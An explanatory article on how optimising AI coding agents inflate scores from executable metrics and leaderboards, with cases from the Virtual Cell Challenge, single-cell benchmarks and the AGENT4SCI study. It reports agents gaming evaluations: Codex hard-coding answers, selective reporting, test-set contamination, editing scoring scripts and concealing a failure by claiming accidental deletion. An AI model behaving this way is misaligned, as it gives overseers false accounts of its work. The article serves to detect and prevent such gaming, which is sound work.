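# Metric gaming by optimising agents: how to judge scores from leaderboards and executable quality measures

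## How a score can rise while quality does not

An optimising agent is an AI system that writes a program, runs it and uses its score to choose what to write next. Most are large language models with access to a code editor and a command line, and they can repeat the cycle hundreds of times with no person watching. They depend on an *executable quality measure*, which is a program that runs a candidate and returns a number, such as the share of tests passed, a forecast error or a running time. Sometimes that number improves while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or improves much less. *Metric gaming* is any such improvement in the number, whatever the cause, including luck.

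*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) uses "empirical software" to mean software designed to maximise a measurable score, typically its fit to existing observations. One example is a program that detects deforestation in satellite images. A problem that such software can solve is called a "scorable task". The paper's system, now known as Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), writes empirical software automatically. Many scorable tasks have a *public leaderboard*, an open ranking of entries by their score on a common dataset. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, publishes many of these leaderboards. Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 Kaggle practice competitions and compared it with human entrants by its leaderboard percentile.

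### The search loop

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran a very simple version of the loop on a real product, an app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The program had to identify which verses a speaker had recited from a noisy speech-recognition transcript, then split the transcript by verse. The agent received a frozen dataset, a scoring script that it could read but not change, and one nearly empty file to edit. In each round it changed one thing in the file, saved the version, ran the script and logged the score. It kept the change if the score improved; otherwise it went back to the previous version and tried something else. A run ended after 30 rounds or an hour, or earlier if about 15 rounds had brought no gain.

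More elaborate systems differ mostly in how they choose what to revise. ERA keeps a tree of program versions and balances extending the high scorers against exploring other branches. AIRA2, a research agent that Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIRA2*, keeps a population of programs and draws the next one to revise by rank. In a population of N programs, the program with rank r (1 is the best) has a chance of selection proportional to

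(N − r + 1)^(1/T)

where T is a setting that controls how strongly the search favours the leaders. The experiments used T = 0.2, so the exponent was 5. With ten programs, the best one then gets about 45% of the draws and the runner-up 27%, while the worst gets roughly one in 220,000.

In all these designs, the score determines which programs the search builds on, so a scoring error in one round carries over into later ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw bugs in evaluation code produce perfect scores regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search. For a related reason, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) treats the scoring program as a component of the search system. A leaderboard position does not show whether a gain came from better search or from a weak evaluator.

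### Search data, held-out data, held-out tasks and baselines

Suppose a bakery wants a program that forecasts how many loaves its main shop will sell each day. It has two years of sales records (730 days), and it scores each program by the share of days on which the forecast is within ten loaves of actual sales.

The bakery gives an agent 500 of those days, picked at random. These are the *search data*, whose scores guide the agent. The other 230 days are *held-out data*. They are of the same kind, but neither the agent nor the person who picks the final program sees their scores. A *held-out task* differs more from the search data because it uses a different dataset, population, period or problem. Here it could be the bakery's other branches, or the following year. The *external baseline* is a reference result that the agent and its developers did not produce or tune, scored under the same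 rules. Here it could be the score for the shop manager's old habit of baking whatever sold on the same weekday last week. If her habit scores 0.85, a program that scores 0.86 is only slightly better.

The condition about picking the final program is easy to overlook. AIRA2 uses 80% of its labelled data for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final program. The agent never sees a score from that last 10%, but this data still doesn't count as held-out in the sense used here, because it is used to choose the program. AIRA2 also has a separate test set, which does count as held-out data.

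### Four differences between score and quality

Akhbari uses the term "proxy-quality gap" for the difference between the score that a search maximises and the true quality of the result, and notes that in practice nobody can compute true quality. One can still measure most of the gap by breaking it into parts. The table shows this breakdown for the bakery program, with invented figures.

| What the bakery measures | Score | Drop from the line above | Name of the drop |
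|---|---|---|---|
| Score reported at the end of the search | 0.93 | | |
| Clean rerun on the same 500 days | 0.90 | 0.03 | Exploit |
| Fresh days from the same shop | 0.86 | 0.04 | Overfitting |
| Other branches, following year | 0.78 | 0.08 | Narrowness |
| Usefulness for the purpose, on the same scale | 0.70 | 0.08 | Metric failure |

The reported score exceeds the true quality by 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.23. These differences always add up to the full gap because each score in the middle of the table is added once and subtracted once. The labels given to the differences are more open to dispute than their total.

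A clean rerun can reveal an exploit. Somebody other than the agent sets up the finished program on a fresh machine with an untouched copy of the scoring program, then scores it on the same search data. If the score is 0.03 worse, the agent might have altered its copy of the scoring program to skip days on which the forecast crashed, but the difference might also have an innocent cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models to write faster code, reports that some scores based on running times shift substantially when the same programs run again, so one rerun proves little about such scores.

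Reruns also fail for ordinary reasons. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, checked 96 code repositories that research agents had produced together with written reports, and 33 of them reproduced their reported numbers. Most of the failures they analysed came from missing data, broken pipelines and incomplete code. In one case, an image-quality figure reported as 32.24 was 30.66 on the rerun because a file that should have contained a trained model contained a web page, so only part of the pipeline could run. A successful rerun is also weak evidence, because in eight of the 33 the code differed from what the report claimed.

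**Overfitting.** An agent that tries hundreds of forecasting rules will keep some that fit these 500 days by luck, and the more rules it tries, the more luck the winner's score tends to contain. Testing on fresh days from the same shop removes that part of the score. It also removes the benefit of hard-coded answers, which the clean rerun does not. If the program contains a line stating that the shop sold 212 loaves on 14 March, a rerun on the same data reproduces the benefit exactly. Hard-coded answers are an exploit in the ordinary sense, but this split counts them as overfitting. *RIDAR* (2026), a system for detecting misconduct by research agents, makes a similar distinction between "evaluator gaming", which means exploiting how a fixed evaluator computes, and "test-case exploitation", which means letting evaluation data shape the method.

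The Quran app is a real example. Its error score ran from 2.0 for an empty program down towards zero, so lower was better. Three runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 0.007, and three runs of Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 0.078. In the winning files, Askarbekuly and colleagues found between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers in each Codex program and none in the Claude programs. One Codex program mapped a garbled transcript straight to its answer. There was no held-out set at that stage, and the scoring script printed the correct verses whenever a program got them wrong.

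For a second study, the researchers held back 107 recordings, told both agents so, stopped printing the answers and isolated the runs from each other. The hard-coding disappeared, and Codex now did better than Claude Code at detecting and splitting verses in the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. The study cannot show which change mattered, because it had only three runs per agent and made all four changes at once, but it shows that a program can contain both memorised answers and a sound method.

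The same study shows how much a single recording can change a *generalisation gap*, the difference between a program's score on search data and its score on held-out data. The error rose by 0.036 to 0.079 in five of the six runs and by 0.543 in the sixth. Nearly all of the rise in the sixth run came from one recording that was not a recitation. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so one mistake added half a point to the error. The bakery's result is also uncertain, though less so. Its score of 0.86 on 230 days has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.045, so its overfitting figure of 0.04 could be chance.

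Weak performance on fresh data can have causes other than overfitting to the search data. Earlier work had found that research agents got worse when they searched for longer, and had attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the stall with agents that made their own data splits and reported their own scores on them. The agents' average percentile against human competitors was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When the same system used one fixed split and the agents no longer controlled the scoring, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. They concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline, though they expect that true overfitting may still appear with more computing power.

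**Narrowness.** The other branches have different customers and perhaps a school next door, so a program fitted to the main shop loses 0.08 there. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) made a similar distinction in image recognition. It built a new test set for a widely used benchmark, found a large drop in accuracy, and divided the drop into three parts. The "adaptivity gap", which corresponds to overfitting here, arises because researchers have tuned their models to the old test set. The "distribution gap" corresponds to narrowness and arises because the new images come from a somewhat different population. The third part, the sampling error of the new test set, is called the "generalization gap", a narrower use of the term than the one above.

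Any of these differences can be negative. Askarbekuly and colleagues also report three exploratory runs with the coding tool Cursor, all of which did better on the held-out recordings than on the search data. A branch with very regular customers could likewise make the bakery's held-out result better than its search result, and hide a loss elsewhere in the table.

In a metric failure, the score measures something other than what its users want. Suppose a bakery wants full shelves and little waste, and scores forecasts against sales. On a day when the bread runs out at noon, the till records 180 loaves sold, although customers would have bought 240. A program that predicts 180 gets a perfect score and leads the bakery to run out again. Rerunning the program, or testing it on new days or at new branches, cannot reveal the problem because every branch records sales in the same way.

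To measure the loss, the bakery has to express usefulness on the same scale as the score. It could ask experienced bakers to judge, for a sample of days, whether each forecast would have led to a sensible amount of baking. If they approve 70% of the forecasts, the last line of the table is 0.70. This is the least certain of the four terms because expert ratings have errors of their own. If nobody has collected ratings, the entry should be blank rather than zero.

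An optimising agent is unlikely to point out that its score has risen without an improvement in quality. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes "metric fixation" in an agent-driven optimisation loop used in industry. The team reported several metrics instead of one, explained to the agent why each mattered, and had people check the results between runs. This helped, but the agent never questioned the metric.

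### Goodhart's law and the question of intent

The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

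*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the law as M = G + ξ, where the measure M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. Selecting for a high M therefore partly selects for a high ξ. This does little harm when the discrepancy is normally distributed, but when extreme discrepancies are common enough to outnumber extreme values of the goal, a better score goes with a worse result among the highest-scoring candidates. Rare, large scoring errors, such as a bug that awards a perfect score, are therefore more dangerous in a search than frequent small ones.

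The model does not require anyone to cheat. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. A measure may track the goal imperfectly, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. It may track the goal only within the usual range. It may have no causal influence on the goal, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. Only the fourth mechanism, the adversarial one, involves someone trying to game the measure.

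This is why the definition of metric gaming leaves intent out. The Codex runs that memorised verse numbers broke no instruction, because the agent was told to lower the error, nothing in its brief ruled out memorising, and the scoring script supplied the answers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, chose the umbrella term "evaluation gaming" for similar reasons. They found severe cases in 5 of the 12 scientific tasks in a pilot study, and they point out that published research code often lacks a clear definition of the metric or a fixed data split, which gives an optimiser flaws to exploit. An agent may still exploit a flaw knowingly, and the record of its reasoning may show this. Intent does not change the bakery's 0.23, but it does affect how far to trust the agent with other work.

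## Testing a metric before an agent optimises it

The bakery can discover the problem of sold-out days before the search begins by scoring forecasts whose quality it already knows. These forecasts are *control submissions*, deliberately bad or ideal entries used to check whether a metric ranks them correctly.

### Four tests

The first test uses three control submissions: random, constant and ideal. For the random one, the bakery shuffles its past sales figures among the days, and for the constant one, it forecasts 200 loaves every day. Both should score badly, and the higher of the two scores is what a program can get without knowing anything about a particular day. The ideal submission requires the true answer. If staff count the customers they turn away on 20 days, and the bread runs out hours before closing on six of them, a forecast equal to what customers wanted scores 14/20, or 0.70,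 while a forecast equal to the till figure scores 1.00. The bakery has learned, without running an agent, that the metric gives the worse forecast a higher score.

The next test is to degrade a good entry in known steps and check that the score falls each time. If the bakery adds 5, 15, 50 or 200 loaves to each day's till figure, the scores are 1.00, 0, 0 and 0, because the metric only counts forecasts within ten loaves. A forecast that misses by 200 loaves scores the same as one that misses by 15, so a program can make absurd forecasts on difficult days without losing any more points.

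The next test is to apply transformations that add no information about the answer, such as multiplying every number by ten, taking logarithms or submitting each row twice. These may lower the score but should not raise it, unless they correct a real error, for example by raising every value in a forecast that is always 10% too low. Computing a plain measure of error alongside the score usually shows whether the improvement is real. If the score rises while the error grows, the metric is suspect.

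A final precaution is to keep some measures out of the search. The bakery could record how many loaves it throws away and how many customers leave with nothing, and compute both only for the finished program. As with held-out data, nobody should use these figures to choose between programs.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025

The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, ran a competition in 2025 whose metrics would have failed several of these tests. Competitors predicted how human embryonic stem cells respond when a technique called CRISPRi reduces the activity of one gene, an intervention known as a *perturbation*. Each entry contained simulated cells with an activity level for each of about 18,000 genes. BiopharmaTrend (2025) reported that the competition used 150 perturbations for training, 50 for the public leaderboard and another 100 for the final ranking.

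Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted results. These were mostly teams of people, so the case shows what can happen when many competitors optimise a weak metric, but it is not evidence of how agents behave. An agent with access to the same leaderboard would have had the same opportunities to exploit the metric.

The competition used three metrics:

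- The *perturbation discrimination score* (PDS) compares each predicted change with the true changes for all perturbations, and ranks them by distance. It is 1 if the right perturbation always comes out closest and about 0.5 for random guesses.
- The *differential expression score* (DES) is the share of significantly changed genes that the prediction also identifies. If a prediction flags more genes than truly changed, the scoring program keeps only those with the largest predicted changes, up to the true number.
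- The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average difference between predicted and true activity across all genes, so lower is better.

Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, describes how the scoring program combined them. It compared each metric with a constant control submission, which predicted that every perturbation would have the average effect seen in the training data. An entry that did worse than this baseline on a metric got 0 for it, and a perfect entry got 1. The final score was the average of the three. If s is an entry's raw score and b is the baseline's, the scaled scores are

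PDS and DES: max(0, (s − b) / (1 − b))

MAE: max(0, (b − s) / b)

The participant lcmchris lists the baseline's raw scores as 0.514 for PDS, 0.106 for DES and 0.027 for MAE. An entry with a PDS of 0.519, a DES of 0.239 and an MAE of 0.157 would therefore get scaled scores of 0.010, 0.149 and 0, which average 0.053. This matches the 5.3 (out of 100) that Chu reports for such an entry in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*.

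The scaling also changed the weights. An extra 0.01 of raw PDS was worth 0.01/0.486, or 0.021, while an extra 0.01 of raw DES was worth 0.01/0.894, or 0.011. PDS therefore counted for almost twice as much as DES, although they appear to have equal weight in the formula. The team that finished second noticed this and designed its entry accordingly.

### How transformations raised the scores

In October 2025, many posts on the competition's chat forum reported that simple transformations of the submitted data could multiply a score. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes two: increasing the variance of the predictions, and replacing each count x with log(1 + x). In some cases, random data transformed this way scored higher than the top models.

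PDS rewarded larger predictions because it measured distance by adding up the absolute differences over all genes. In an invented example with two genes, perturbation A truly changes the genes by +1.0 and +0.8, and perturbation B by −0.1 and +0.1. A model predicts +0.3 and +0.2 for A, and gets B exactly right. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the model's predictions by ten.

| Prediction | Distance to true A | Distance to true B | Closest match |
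|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 1.3 | 0.5 | B (wrong) |
| A, times ten | 3.2 | 5.0 | A (right) |
| B, original | 1.8 | 0 | B (right) |
| B, times ten | 2.2 | 1.8 | B (right) |

The model now identifies both perturbations, but its average error per gene has risen from 0.33 to 1.25. If a predicted change p is larger in size than the true change t, then |p − t| = |p| − sign(p) × t. The sum of |p| over the genes is the same whichever true perturbation the program compares, so the predictions affect the ranking only through their signs. A model that predicts roughly which genes go up and which go down can therefore improve its PDS by exaggerating all its predicted changes.

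Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, found that PDS is sensitive to scaling and also depends heavily on the choice of distance measure. They also competed, finishing third with a method whose last step multiplied its predictions by a factor chosen to improve PDS on the training data. Arc Institute maintains that PDS's behaviour "isn't a bug per se", since the metric mainly rewards the right pattern of changes and the exact sizes matter less. That is reasonable for one metric, provided another penalises the wrong sizes.

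MAE should have penalised large errors, but its scaled score could not fall below zero. Almost every model did worse than the baseline on MAE, and beyond that point further errors did not lower the score, as in the bakery's test with 15 and 200 extra loaves. Lapierre reports that the winning entry had the lowest MAE of the top ten, at over 37 times the baseline's.

He considers the floor at zero the biggest mistake in the design, and calculates that without it all of the top 50 would have had negative overall scores. But simply removing the floor would have let MAE decide the ranking almost alone. An MAE of 37 times the baseline gives a scaled score of −36, and even perfect results on the other two metrics could then only lift the average score to about −11. A cautious prediction close to the average would have been hard to beat. A floor somewhat below zero, or a limit on the error an entry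 may have, would have kept the penalty without letting it dominate.

Chu explains a separate weakness in DES. Entrants supplied simulated control cells as well as perturbed ones, and the scoring program looked for genes that differed between the two. Some teams left the control cells as raw counts and converted the perturbed cells to log(1 + x). This turns a count of 100 into 4.6, a 22-fold drop, but a count of 1 into 0.69, a drop of less than a third. Nearly every gene then appears to have changed, and the most active genes appear to have changed most. The program kept the genes with the largest apparent changes. In the real data, highly active genes are also the ones that most often change significantly, so the trick earned good scores without using any information about the perturbation.

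The organisers updated the scoring program to reject mismatched data. Chu got round the check by setting the control cells close to zero and submitting the same average untreated cell as the prediction for every perturbation. On the training data, this reached a DES of 0.32, three times the baseline, and an overall score of 10.19. Chu had the idea too late to try it on the leaderboard. The update had blocked one transformation, but entrants still supplied the control cells used in the comparison. A scoring program that used its own control cells would have prevented this.

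### What the control submissions showed

Lapierre also created a nearly ideal entry by splitting the real cells for each perturbation into two halves and scoring one half as a prediction of the other. Its DES should have been near 1 but was about 0.39. He traced the shortfall to genes with almost no activity, where one or two stray readings can change a gene's rank enough to make it significant in the statistical test. For perturbations with weak effects, nearly all the genes flagged as changed were noise that no model could predict.

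Chu's doctored entry, which was identical for every perturbation, thus scored within 0.07 of a repeat of the real experiment. The comparison is rough, since half the cells give a noisier result than a full repeat would. But a metric that gives a constant entry and a near-ideal one almost the same score has little room to distinguish good models from bad.

Another bad entry came from Chu's teammate Harlan Stevens. For each gene the team had to predict, he copied the response of the training gene with the most similar name. This scored 4.78, which beat matching genes by their known biological functions (4.46) and by a more advanced measure of gene similarity (3.40). The result is less absurd than it looks because about half the genes had no similar name, and for those he submitted unperturbed cells, whereas the other two methods forced a match for every gene. The scores also predate a bug fix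 in PDS. Still, a test like this takes about an hour, and a surprising result shows the organiser what to investigate next.

Simple models did well in the competition. Lapierre came 38th using kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, on the average response to each perturbation. The biotechnology company Turbine finished 15th with a similar regression model, which it describes in *How did we get a regression model to the top*. *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* describes a model that trained in minutes, entered by a team that included pablormier. Weak metrics are only one possible explanation. Turbine argues that the cells within each perturbation were so alike that the dataset amounted to about 300 useful data points, too few for a complex model to show an advantage.

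The organisers concluded that models were "not yet consistently outperforming naive baselines across all metrics", though they saw real progress in telling perturbations apart and identifying changed genes. They also argued that teams could not win just by knowing the quirks of PDS, because they still needed biological signal to do well on DES. Chu's experiment weakens that argument but does not refute it, since an overall score of about 10 on training data does not show that the trick could have won. The top teams used real biological data and also tuned their predictions to the metric, and the final ranking cannot show how much each contributed.

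Arc Institute did not want to change the rules midway, so it added a Generalist Prize. It took the 50 final entries with the highest scores on the original metrics, ranked them on seven metrics (the original three and four more), and gave the prize to the entry with the best average rank. The winner, Altos Labs, had not finished in the top three. The prize rewarded broader performance, but a good model whose predictions were not exaggerated might never have reached the top 50.

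### The 2026 edition

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) drew the lesson that a narrow scoring function "invites optimization against the metric". The final ranking used an aggregate of six metrics, which the organisers described on the competition's website. The task was also harder, because competitors received no training set and had to predict responses in cell lines they had seen only in an undisturbed state. The organisers used three cell lines to score the live leaderboard and three others to determine the final result.

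The results came out in November 2026. Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399, ahead of two independent researchers competing as FlowState (0.3348) and the drug-discovery company Xaira (0.3263), according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Illumina (2026) announced that its predictions matched the experiments most closely "across a wide range of biologically meaningful metrics".

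Arc Institute's own analysis, as DeepTech reports it, is more mixed. In the experiments, a perturbation typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly. In the validation phase, Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500, and Xaira's between 122 and 136. The models also predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. Among the top ten in that phase, the similarity was 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the experiments. An entry could evidently lead a six-metric ranking while predicting more than ten times as many changed genes as the experiments found.

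The analysis included something close to a transformation test. Most leading teams first predicted the average response to a perturbation and then generated individual cells from it. Changing only how they generated the cells could move the final score by 0.004, twice the gap of about 0.002 between third and fourth place. The test is imperfect because a better method of generating cells might capture real variation among them. Even so, the order of third and fourth place means little, while Illumina's lead of 0.105 is far too large to come from the method of generating cells.

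David Burke, an adviser to the organisers, said at the award event that current models add little to looking up the real measurement in another cell line. This suggests another control submission for this task, consisting of the measured response from another cell line, copied unchanged. The control could cover most of the test, because a public dataset on one cell line, K562, already included 277 of the 300 genes. The organisers changed the task, the data and the metrics together, so one cannot tell from the results how much the larger panel helped.

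### Metrics for combining single-cell datasets

A metric can also fail without thousands of competitors optimising it. When several laboratories measure the same types of cell, differences in equipment and handling make cells from one laboratory resemble each other more than they should. Biologists call each laboratory's set of measurements a *batch*. Integration software places all the cells on a common map, called an embedding, where batches should mix and different cell types should stay apart. ERA's single-cell programs are compared using metrics for this task.

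One widely used metric is the silhouette score. For each cell, a is the average distance to the other cells in its own group, and b is the average distance to the cells in the nearest other group. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score s is close to 1 when the groups are far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. A high score is good when the groups are cell types, but batches should overlap, so benchmarks score them with 1 − |s|, which equals 1 when mixing is perfect.

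Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, showed that the batch version of the silhouette score can reward poor mixing because it compares each batch only with the nearest other batch. Suppose four laboratories supply cells of one type. On the map, the cells from laboratories 1 and 2 overlap completely, as do those from 3 and 4, but the two pairs lie far apart. For a cell from laboratory 1, the average distance is 1 both to its own batch and to laboratory 2's. Then s = (1 − 1)/1 = 0, and the batch score is a perfect 1. The formula ignores the distance to laboratories 3 and 4. If the software moved the pairs ten times further apart, the score would still be 1, so testing the metric on progressively worse maps would expose the flaw.

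Rautenstrauch and Ohler also describe a different weakness in the version for cell types. It favours compact, round groups, although real cell types can form long or irregular shapes. An algorithm that squeezes each type into a tight ball improves its score whether or not the cells are that similar.

In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) trained a small neural network, Islander, on cell-type labels. It learned to gather all the cells with the same label into one "island", whichever batch they came from. This improves the batch metrics because each island mixes batches, and the cell-type metrics because the islands are compact and well separated. Islander outscored established integration methods.

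But the positions of the islands relative to each other had lost much of their meaning. In a developing organ, immature cells gradually become mature ones, and a good map places intermediate cells between the two. Islander could split this continuous path into separate islands and move them apart without losing much of its score, because the standard metrics mostly measured whether cells matched their labels. The researchers therefore proposed another metric, scGraph, which measures how well the relationships between cell types on the map agree with those found within individual batches.

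### What an average hides

Benchmarks usually combine several metrics into one *composite score*, most often by averaging them. Suppose one program scores 0.30 on each of three metrics, and another scores 0.05, 0.90 and 0.00. Their averages are 0.30 and 0.32, so the second program ranks higher even though it nearly fails one metric and completely fails another. An agent that sees only the average will keep the second program and build on it.

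Other formulas also have drawbacks. A geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, would give the second program 0 and the first 0.30. But it would have given almost every team in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge 0, because almost all of them scored 0 on MAE. Averaging ranks, as the Generalist Prize did, prevents one extreme value from dominating but doesn't show how bad that value is. Among 50 entries, one that comes first on six metrics and last on the seventh has an average rank of 8, and beats an entry that comes ninth on all seven. A more robust approach is to set a minimum for each metric before the search, reject any program that falls below one, and report every component score next to the composite.

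The argument for using more metrics is that a trick that improves one often harms another. Exaggerated predictions raised PDS but ruined MAE, and a working penalty for MAE would have removed the trick's advantage. Turbine similarly defends the 2025 metrics as a reasonable first attempt to capture different aspects of a prediction. But an agent can optimise six metrics just as it can optimise one, because it still receives a number to raise. Adding metrics also offers little protection if they share a weakness. Islander did well on several metrics at once because those metrics relied on the same labels.

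Additional metrics can also introduce flaws. One of the four that Arc Institute added for the Generalist Prize measures how well a model ranks the truly changed genes above the others, and Turbine found that it gives unexpectedly high scores to models that predict only averages. Changes meant to fix a metric need the same scrutiny. In *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, Palla discusses a proposal to measure changes against the average perturbed cell instead of an untreated one, so that a model gains nothing by predicting the average. He considers the new metrics better overall but warns that they give biased estimates of performance.

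On this evidence, a panel is worth having if its metrics fail in different ways and each can still lower the score of an entry that does badly on it. The number of metrics matters less. A six-metric panel still gave first place to a model that predicted far too many changed genes, and this only became clear in a separate comparison with the experiments. Turbine recommends judging such models by their eventual use, for example by whether they correctly predict which cells survive a treatment. Such measurements are often too slow or expensive to run hundreds of times during a search, so they are good candidates for measures to keep out of the search.

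## Keeping the agent away from the scoring program

Keeping a measure out of the search only works if the agent cannot access it. An agent with a command line can usually open any file on its machine, edit scripts and read files left by earlier runs. If those files include the scoring program or the correct answers, even a sound metric can return a meaningless score.

### Four kinds of gaming in published research code

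Zhong and colleagues wanted to know whether coding agents can improve the best published models on scientific benchmarks. In their pilot study, an agent received a paper with its code and data, exactly as the original researchers had released them, and tried to improve the reported score. Zhong and colleagues sorted the severe cases, which they found in 5 of the 12 tasks, into four kinds:

- *Selective reporting.* The agent scores its model on a favourable part of the test set and presents the result as the overall score. At the bakery, it might leave out public holidays.
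- *Test-set contamination.* The agent uses information from the test set to build its model or to choose between models. It might look up average sales on the 230 held-out days and shift its forecasts to match.
- *Metric manipulation.* The agent edits the scoring script, invents its own way of scoring or declares the official metric wrong. It might widen the permitted error from ten loaves to twenty.
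- *Direct hard-coding.* The agent writes the final outputs into the program, or copies predictions from an earlier run. The researchers also put here agents that hid a failure by claiming to have deleted a valid model by accident.

A clean rerun with the official script on the whole test set removes the benefit of selective reporting and metric manipulation. To expose contamination and hard-coding, evaluators need data the agent has never seen.

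### Repairing the tasks

The researchers then built AGENT4SCI, a collection of 25 tasks from 20 benchmarks in fields ranging from astronomy to genomics. They began by reproducing each baseline: they ran the published method and checked its score against the score reported in its paper.

A mismatch at this stage can make an agent look much better than it is. The benchmark GTPBD tests whether a model can outline terraced fields in images taken from above. Its paper reports a score of 57.2 out of 100, but the researchers got 69.9 when they reproduced it, because the released test set lacks images from five countries with especially difficult terrain. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 73.4, which is 28% higher than the published score but only 5% higher than the reproduced one.

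The researchers then fixed the data splits. CarbonGlobe, a benchmark for forecasting the carbon stored in forests, came with code that used the test set to choose between saved versions of a model. People wrote that code, so contamination can happen without an agent. The researchers instead set aside a tenth of the training data for this choice, and the baseline's error rose from 0.571 to 0.604. Part of that rise may come from having less training data rather than from removing the contamination.

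They also isolated the tasks in containers, which are sealed software environments. One container has the paper, the repaired code, and the training and validation data. Another has the test data and the scoring script, and the two share no files.

Each run has three stages. One agent tries to improve the model and submits its code and trained model, but cannot score anything on the test set. A second agent runs the submitted model on the test set with the standard script. A third checks the logs and code for misconduct. The validation data therefore serve as search data, and the test set as held-out data.

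### Results on the repaired tasks

Four agents worked on every benchmark, each with 12 hours, eight high-end processors and no human help. The table shows their relative improvement over the reproduced baselines on the test sets. The paper reports the means, and the other two columns are calculated from its results for each benchmark.

| Agent | Mean gain | Median gain | Benchmarks below baseline |
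|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% | 5.6% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 3.1% | 5 of 20 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 4 of 20 |

Two benchmarks account for more than half of Opus's mean, and without them the mean would be 5.4%. By median, Sonnet is slightly ahead of Opus, and Codex is ahead of Gemini. The researchers advise against reading the averages as a ranking.

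At least one agent improved on the baseline in every benchmark, and the best gains ranged from 1.1% to 64.4%. The smallest of these could be luck, because each is the best of four test scores and most scores come from a single run. On ATAT, a benchmark for classifying astronomical events, the best gain was 1.5%, while the gains from four runs of Opus ranged from −0.3% to 0.9%. Some of the large gains are much less likely to be luck. On Mars-Bench, which uses images of the surface of Mars, Opus replaced an object detector with a better one, and the gains from its four runs ranged from 44.3% to 47.6%. Most of the improvements came from familiar engineering like this, and few came from new scientific ideas.

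A separate three-day run on CarbonGlobe shows why the sealed test set was useful. Codex blended the predictions of dozens of models and cut the validation error by 37%, from 0.604 to 0.379. On the test set, the error was 0.753, worse than the baseline. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. However, they report the validation error for the blend and the test error for a single model, so the two may not be directly comparable.

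Claude Opus 4.6 audited all the main runs and flagged none. Because it belongs to the same family as two of the competing agents, the researchers had three models from different companies re-audit 40 runs, half of the total. All 120 verdicts were clean. The three models had also caught the gaming in all five known cases from the pilot. But those cases were severe, and the researchers say they cannot rule out subtler behaviour, such as a self-serving reading of the task.

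### What the pilot and the main study cannot show together

The drop from 5 gamed tasks out of 12 to no flagged runs out of 80 is too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't measure the effect of the repairs, because the two studies used different sets of tasks. The main study also selected its tasks strictly, accepting only ten of the 497 papers in one conference's datasets and benchmarks track. Reasons for rejection included missing training code, results the researchers could not reproduce and unclear targets, all of which make gaming easier. The main study's tasks therefore had fewer such flaws even before any repairs.

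The main study also introduced its safeguards all at once. Its agents got fixed splits, isolated containers, an outside scorer and a written ban on cheating, which may have some effect of its own. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks, adding one safeguard at a time.

The clean record also does not show that the agents were no longer inclined to take shortcuts, because an agent that never computes the official score cannot report it selectively. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a trustworthy score, but it matters for predicting how the same agent would behave in a less secure environment.

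The benchmarks are public, so an agent with internet access could in principle download the test data. The instructions forbade this and the auditors looked for it, but leaving the test files out of the container does not prevent it, so an unpublished test set would be safer.

### Training on the metric: PFDelta

The largest gain in AGENT4SCI is also the hardest to classify. In PFDelta, a model predicts the state of an electricity grid, including its voltages. The metric, power balance loss, measures how far the prediction violates the rule that the power entering each point of the grid must equal the power leaving it. Opus reduced the loss from 0.39 to 0.14, or by 64.4%, partly by adding a squared version of the same quantity to the error that the model minimises during training. Three further runs gained 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%, and the researchers report that only two of the four runs came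 up with this idea.

The rules allowed this, and there is a good case for it. Anyone can calculate the imbalance from a prediction without knowing the correct answer, so the agent needed no test data. The balance rule is also a law of physics, and a grid operator wants predictions that obey it.

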